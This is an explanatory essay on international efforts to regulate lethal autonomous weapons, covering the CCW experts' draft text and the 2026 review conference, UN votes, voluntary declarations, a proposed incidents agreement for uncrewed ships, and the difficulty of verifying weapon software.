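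The experts' two-tier draft prohibits some systems and sets conditions on the rest. Existing law already forbids nearly everything it prohibits. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as those laws require.

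The second tier goes further. States should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase close to the British one, through measures that include:

- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
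- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself

The small NATO country's 400 radar-hunting drones could meet these conditions fairly easily. Each drone attacks certain radars in a set area for a set time. A self-destruct timer could replace a recall link, because the draft allows either. The US Senate committee's June draft, by contrast, seemed to require a way for people to intervene. The country would need a legal review before fielding the drones, and another if a new target library had a "significant impact" on what they attack.

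The draft gives most of these duties to "States", and each government can decide whether a minister, a general or a captain carries them out. Defence ministries normally do the testing and legal reviews. The duty not to acquire weapons that cannot be used lawfully also concerns the people who buy them. But a government could comply while letting a colonel launch all 400 drones. The draft does not cover who may send them into a conflict, what the manufacturer may forbid or how many the country is willing to lose.

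The draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, so it does not cover software that draws up target lists. As a CCW text, it would probably also apply only in armed conflict, and so would not cover a peacetime patrol near a rival's coast or armed drones that a leader sent against demonstrators.

Senior leaders could still learn of problems through one rule, which requires states to have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. A drone nearly hitting a fishing boat would probably not qualify, so the rule covers less than the repository of near misses that the Senate committee proposed.

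### What changed before September

The December draft of the text restricted autonomous weapons to targeting "military objects", but this restriction was gone by July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a more precise version that would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but its passengers may be civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

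The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a serious risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it worries that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them. Both additions would leave the radar-hunting drones legal. The ban on targeting people would make a drone that hunts infantry illegal no matter who approved it, so it would take that decision away from ministers instead of regulating how they make it.

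The experts adopted their final text on 4 September. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

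The most useful part of the UN text may be its definition of these weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed to it. Like the Pentagon's directive, the definition distinguishes between weapons that attack a specific group of targets chosen by planners and weapons that select their own targets within a category, so the radar-hunting drones count as autonomous. The chair explained in a session recorded by the United Nations that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The Pentagon classifies weapons by their intended use, so the UN definition could turn out to be broader.

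Governments agreed on the text but not on its legal force. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that "must" refers only to duties each state already has. It also objected to using the text as the basis for a treaty. On this reading, the text leaves a Turkish defence minister's legal duties unchanged.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee responsible for the text, had proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a large rise in support. The campaign's August count of just over 70 covered states that were ready to negotiate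 on the experts' text, while the later count also included states that were merely open to a binding instrument.

Support on this scale was not enough under the consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. By about 2 a.m. on 21 November, it no longer included a commitment to a treaty, only one to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m., the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone, and states were to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

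The expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate for treaty negotiations. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks serious governments will now have to pursue one elsewhere.

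The change of verb probably matters less than the campaigners' disappointment suggests. Russia and the United States could have blocked a protocol in 2028 even under a mandate to negotiate one. Supporters lost more earlier that night by giving up the presumption that the result would be binding. Opponents can now spend two years weakening the content and still choose a non-binding form at the end.

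Governments have gone outside the CCW before. Frustrated supporters of a landmine ban negotiated their own treaty in 1997, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did the same in 2008. China, Russia and the United States joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members and help stigmatize the weapons elsewhere, but it would probably begin without the armies that matter most. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

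### Votes in New York

No state has a veto at the UN General Assembly. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

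The size of the majority is a little misleading because the resolution calls for "an instrument", which could be voluntary. This may be why far more states voted for it than the 98 on the campaign's list. Assembly resolutions of this kind are also recommendations. They call for diplomatic talks and place no duties on the people who command autonomous forces.

The voting record is a better guide to what governments want. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with American support. By late 2025 the United States was voting against such resolutions. The majority is still very large, but it no longer includes one of the countries whose agreement would do most to make new rules effective.

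The UN General Assembly could start treaty negotiations itself by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

### The duty of senior oversight

A voluntary American initiative comes closest to naming who should be in charge. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it should ensure that senior officials effectively oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. They should also conduct legal reviews, train personnel, test systems throughout their lives and be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways.

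This covers more than the CCW draft or Directive 3000.09, since it applies to military AI in general. Software that draws up target lists surely has high-consequence applications, so senior officials would have to oversee it.

More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, though not China or Russia. It does not define "senior" or "high-consequence", and it has no inspectors or penalties. If the British Army approved its own targeting software because it rated the remaining risk as moderate, Britain could argue that the software was not high-consequence or that an Army general was senior enough. The declaration puts the right duty at roughly the right level, but leaves each government to judge its own compliance.

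The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| Summit | Outcome | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A call to action | About 60 countries, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action" | About 60 countries, including the United States; China declined |
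| A Coruña, February 2026 | A declaration of 20 principles | 35 of the 85 countries present; the United States and China declined |

The A Coruña declaration affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. It encourages clear chains of command and the exchange of information about national oversight, as far as national security allows. These commitments concern how whole armed forces are organised, so they address the strategic level better than most rules about single attacks do. But only about 41 percent of the countries at the summit signed, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

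The summits lost support as they became more specific. American policy also changed between the second and third summits, and countries had become more worried about falling behind in military AI. Three summits are too few to tell whether support fell because governments like principles only while they are vague or because of these other changes.

A global commission attached to REAIM, led by the former South Korean foreign minister Yun Byung-se, published its report *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The report recommends that states build responsibility into military AI from the start of design and keep people answerable for it throughout its life. Officials who order a system would then have duties years before anyone uses it. The commission is made up of experts, and its recommendations are not binding.

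### Two uncrewed ships meet

These frameworks mostly concern how a state manages its own weapons. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS paper, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre proposed that states could address encounters between their machines through an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

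During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other and occasionally collided. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, captains had to keep clear of the other side's ships and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. The two governments gave notice of dangerous activities at sea, and their naval officers met every year to review incidents. The agreement was binding but did not provide for inspectors.

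The old text does not fit uncrewed ships well because it defines a warship as having a crew under naval discipline, a condition that also causes trouble in the law of the sea. Horowitz and Scharre's version would explicitly cover autonomous craft and add measures for marking them, giving notice of where they operate, and keeping them out of certain areas.

Suppose two armed, uncrewed ships, one American and one Chinese, approach each other head-on at night in the South China Sea, both steered by software. At 20 knots each, they close at 40 knots. If they detect each other 10 nautical miles apart, they have 15 minutes before they meet. At 2 nautical miles, they have 3 minutes.

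An agreement could affect the encounter as follows. The notice, closed areas and marking come from Horowitz and Scharre, and the later steps adapt the 1972 agreement and ordinary collision rules.

1. **Before sailing.** Each government has announced that it will have autonomous ships in the area that week, so neither navy mistakes the other's ship for the start of an attack.
2. **On the way.** Both governments have closed the waters around a disputed reef to armed autonomous ships. If the American ship enters, Chinese officers know that something has gone wrong or that someone has broken the agreement.
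3. **At 10 miles.** Lights and a radio signal identify each ship as autonomous. Both ships alert their controllers on shore.
4. **At 5 miles.** Both ships turn to starboard, as ordinary collision rules require. Neither aims a weapon.
5. **If the American ship does not turn.** The Chinese ship moves further out of the way, and Chinese officers call their American counterparts on an agreed channel. The Americans stop their ship or admit that they have lost control of it.
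6. **If the ships collide.** Neither may open fire because of the collision alone. The navies exchange recordings, and each gets its own wreckage back.

Without the agreement, a Chinese commander who saw the American ship hold its course would have to guess whether an officer had ordered this or the software had failed. A phone call could give the commander the answer in time, provided the officers who answered were honest and knew what their ship was doing. The software would also need a strict limit on returning fire, because otherwise the two ships could start fighting before anyone answered the phone.

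This proposal reaches the strategic level because ministers and top commanders have to make the commitments it involves. A drone's operator cannot close a stretch of sea to a rival's ships or promise to return wreckage. Ministers and commanders also have to keep these commitments when their own navy would prefer more freedom.

It also has weaknesses that the 1972 agreement did not. If a ship is marked as uncrewed, a rival knows it can ram or seize that ship without killing anyone, and Iran's seizures of American Saildrones suggest that some governments would find this information useful. Both navies in 1972 also wanted to protect their own sailors, and uncrewed ships remove that incentive.

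Disputed waters would be difficult too. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, despite the agreement, because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there. China and the United States have similar disagreements in the South China Sea. Even if they could not agree on which areas to close, they could still agree on marking and a phone line, because neither measure would require a country to give up a territorial claim.

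### Treaty, existing law or confidence-building?

Supporters of a treaty want one set of rules for everyone, and they want to act before autonomous weapons spread further. After the September session, Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine international law. Türkiye's reservation in the experts' text is an example. Two countries' armies could apply the same sentence but have different duties because only one country had joined the 1977 protocol. A treaty could also prohibit practices that existing law leaves open, such as the use of autonomous weapons against people.

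Russia repeated in September that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it sees no convincing reason for new prohibitions. JURIST reports that the United States prefers voluntary norms. National rules can do a great deal for an army that wants to follow the law. The US Directive 3000.09 identifies the officials who must approve a weapon and the tests it must pass, in more detail than 128 states are likely to accept.

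But a national rule protects other countries only while the government that made it wants to keep it. No foreign government had a say when President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. Existing law is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are lawless, but it does not settle how much a commander must know before launching one, the question the two sides have argued about for years.

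The case for starting with confidence-building is more modest. Two rivals can agree to exchange notices and answer each other's calls without defining autonomous weapons, deciding whether to ban them, or getting 126 other countries to agree. Such measures may prevent a fight that neither side wants, as the 1972 agreement was meant to do, but they do little for civilians once a war has begun. They also would not have helped much in the Gulf in 2026, when the United States and Iran were attacking each other deliberately.

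Governments could do all of this at once. They tend to present the options as alternatives because opponents of a treaty can offer voluntary measures in its place, while supporters fear those measures will become an excuse to avoid it. That fear is reasonable given how the CCW talks ended, but it doesn't justify leaving two navies without a way to discuss a malfunctioning ship while diplomats argue over an instrument in 2027 and 2028.

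Whatever form the instrument takes, a fairly small addition could extend it further toward the strategic level. The text could require each state to name the office that approves autonomous weapons and the office that can suspend their use, and to tell the other parties when either changes. Foreign governments would then know whom to call, and ministers would find it harder to claim after a bad strike that the decision was somebody else's. States could do this without revealing how any weapon works.

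### Can anyone check the software?

Inspectors can count missiles and measure warships, but a weapon's autonomy may depend on its software. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a pilot's approval to attack, and a software update can remove that requirement.

Suppose a treaty bans drones that target people, and a state secretly installs software for targeting people on 40 of its 400 drones. If the software is still installed when inspectors arrive, checking 20 drones at random gives them about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that has it. But the state can remove the software before the inspection and reinstall it afterward, which reduces that chance to zero. The same inspection would work well for a large metal part, which is harder to remove and put back.

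Governments do not want to show a rival how their weapons recognise targets. Türkiye insisted in September that the experts' text must not require anyone to share source code or training data. Even with full access to both, inspectors may be unable to predict what a system trained on millions of images will do in a new place.

A digital fingerprint offers a partial solution. It is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A state could give inspectors the fingerprint of its approved software without showing them the software. After an incident, they could check whether the drone's software matched the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had changed the file, but not that the approved software was lawful. An army that updates its drones every week would also need to register a new fingerprint every week.

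Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed a related method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armed forces would keep a sealed record of each attack, including evidence that a person had ordered it, and give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the record. They could keep the details secret but could not rewrite them before an inquiry. The method works best for drones that transmit data home. A one-way drone under heavy jamming may leave no record, and a state could fail to report its illegal attacks.

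A weapons ban can sometimes hold despite weak verification. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used such lasers widely since. However, few commanders seem to have wanted them badly. The 1972 ban on biological weapons also had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret programme. Autonomous weapons are closer to the biological weapons case in one important respect, because armies facing jammed radio links have a strong reason to cheat.

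States can check compliance more easily if the rules concern observable behavior. A satellite or patrol aircraft can spot an armed uncrewed ship in waters closed to such ships, whatever software it is running. States can also tell when a ship sails without its agreed lights or a government never answers their calls.
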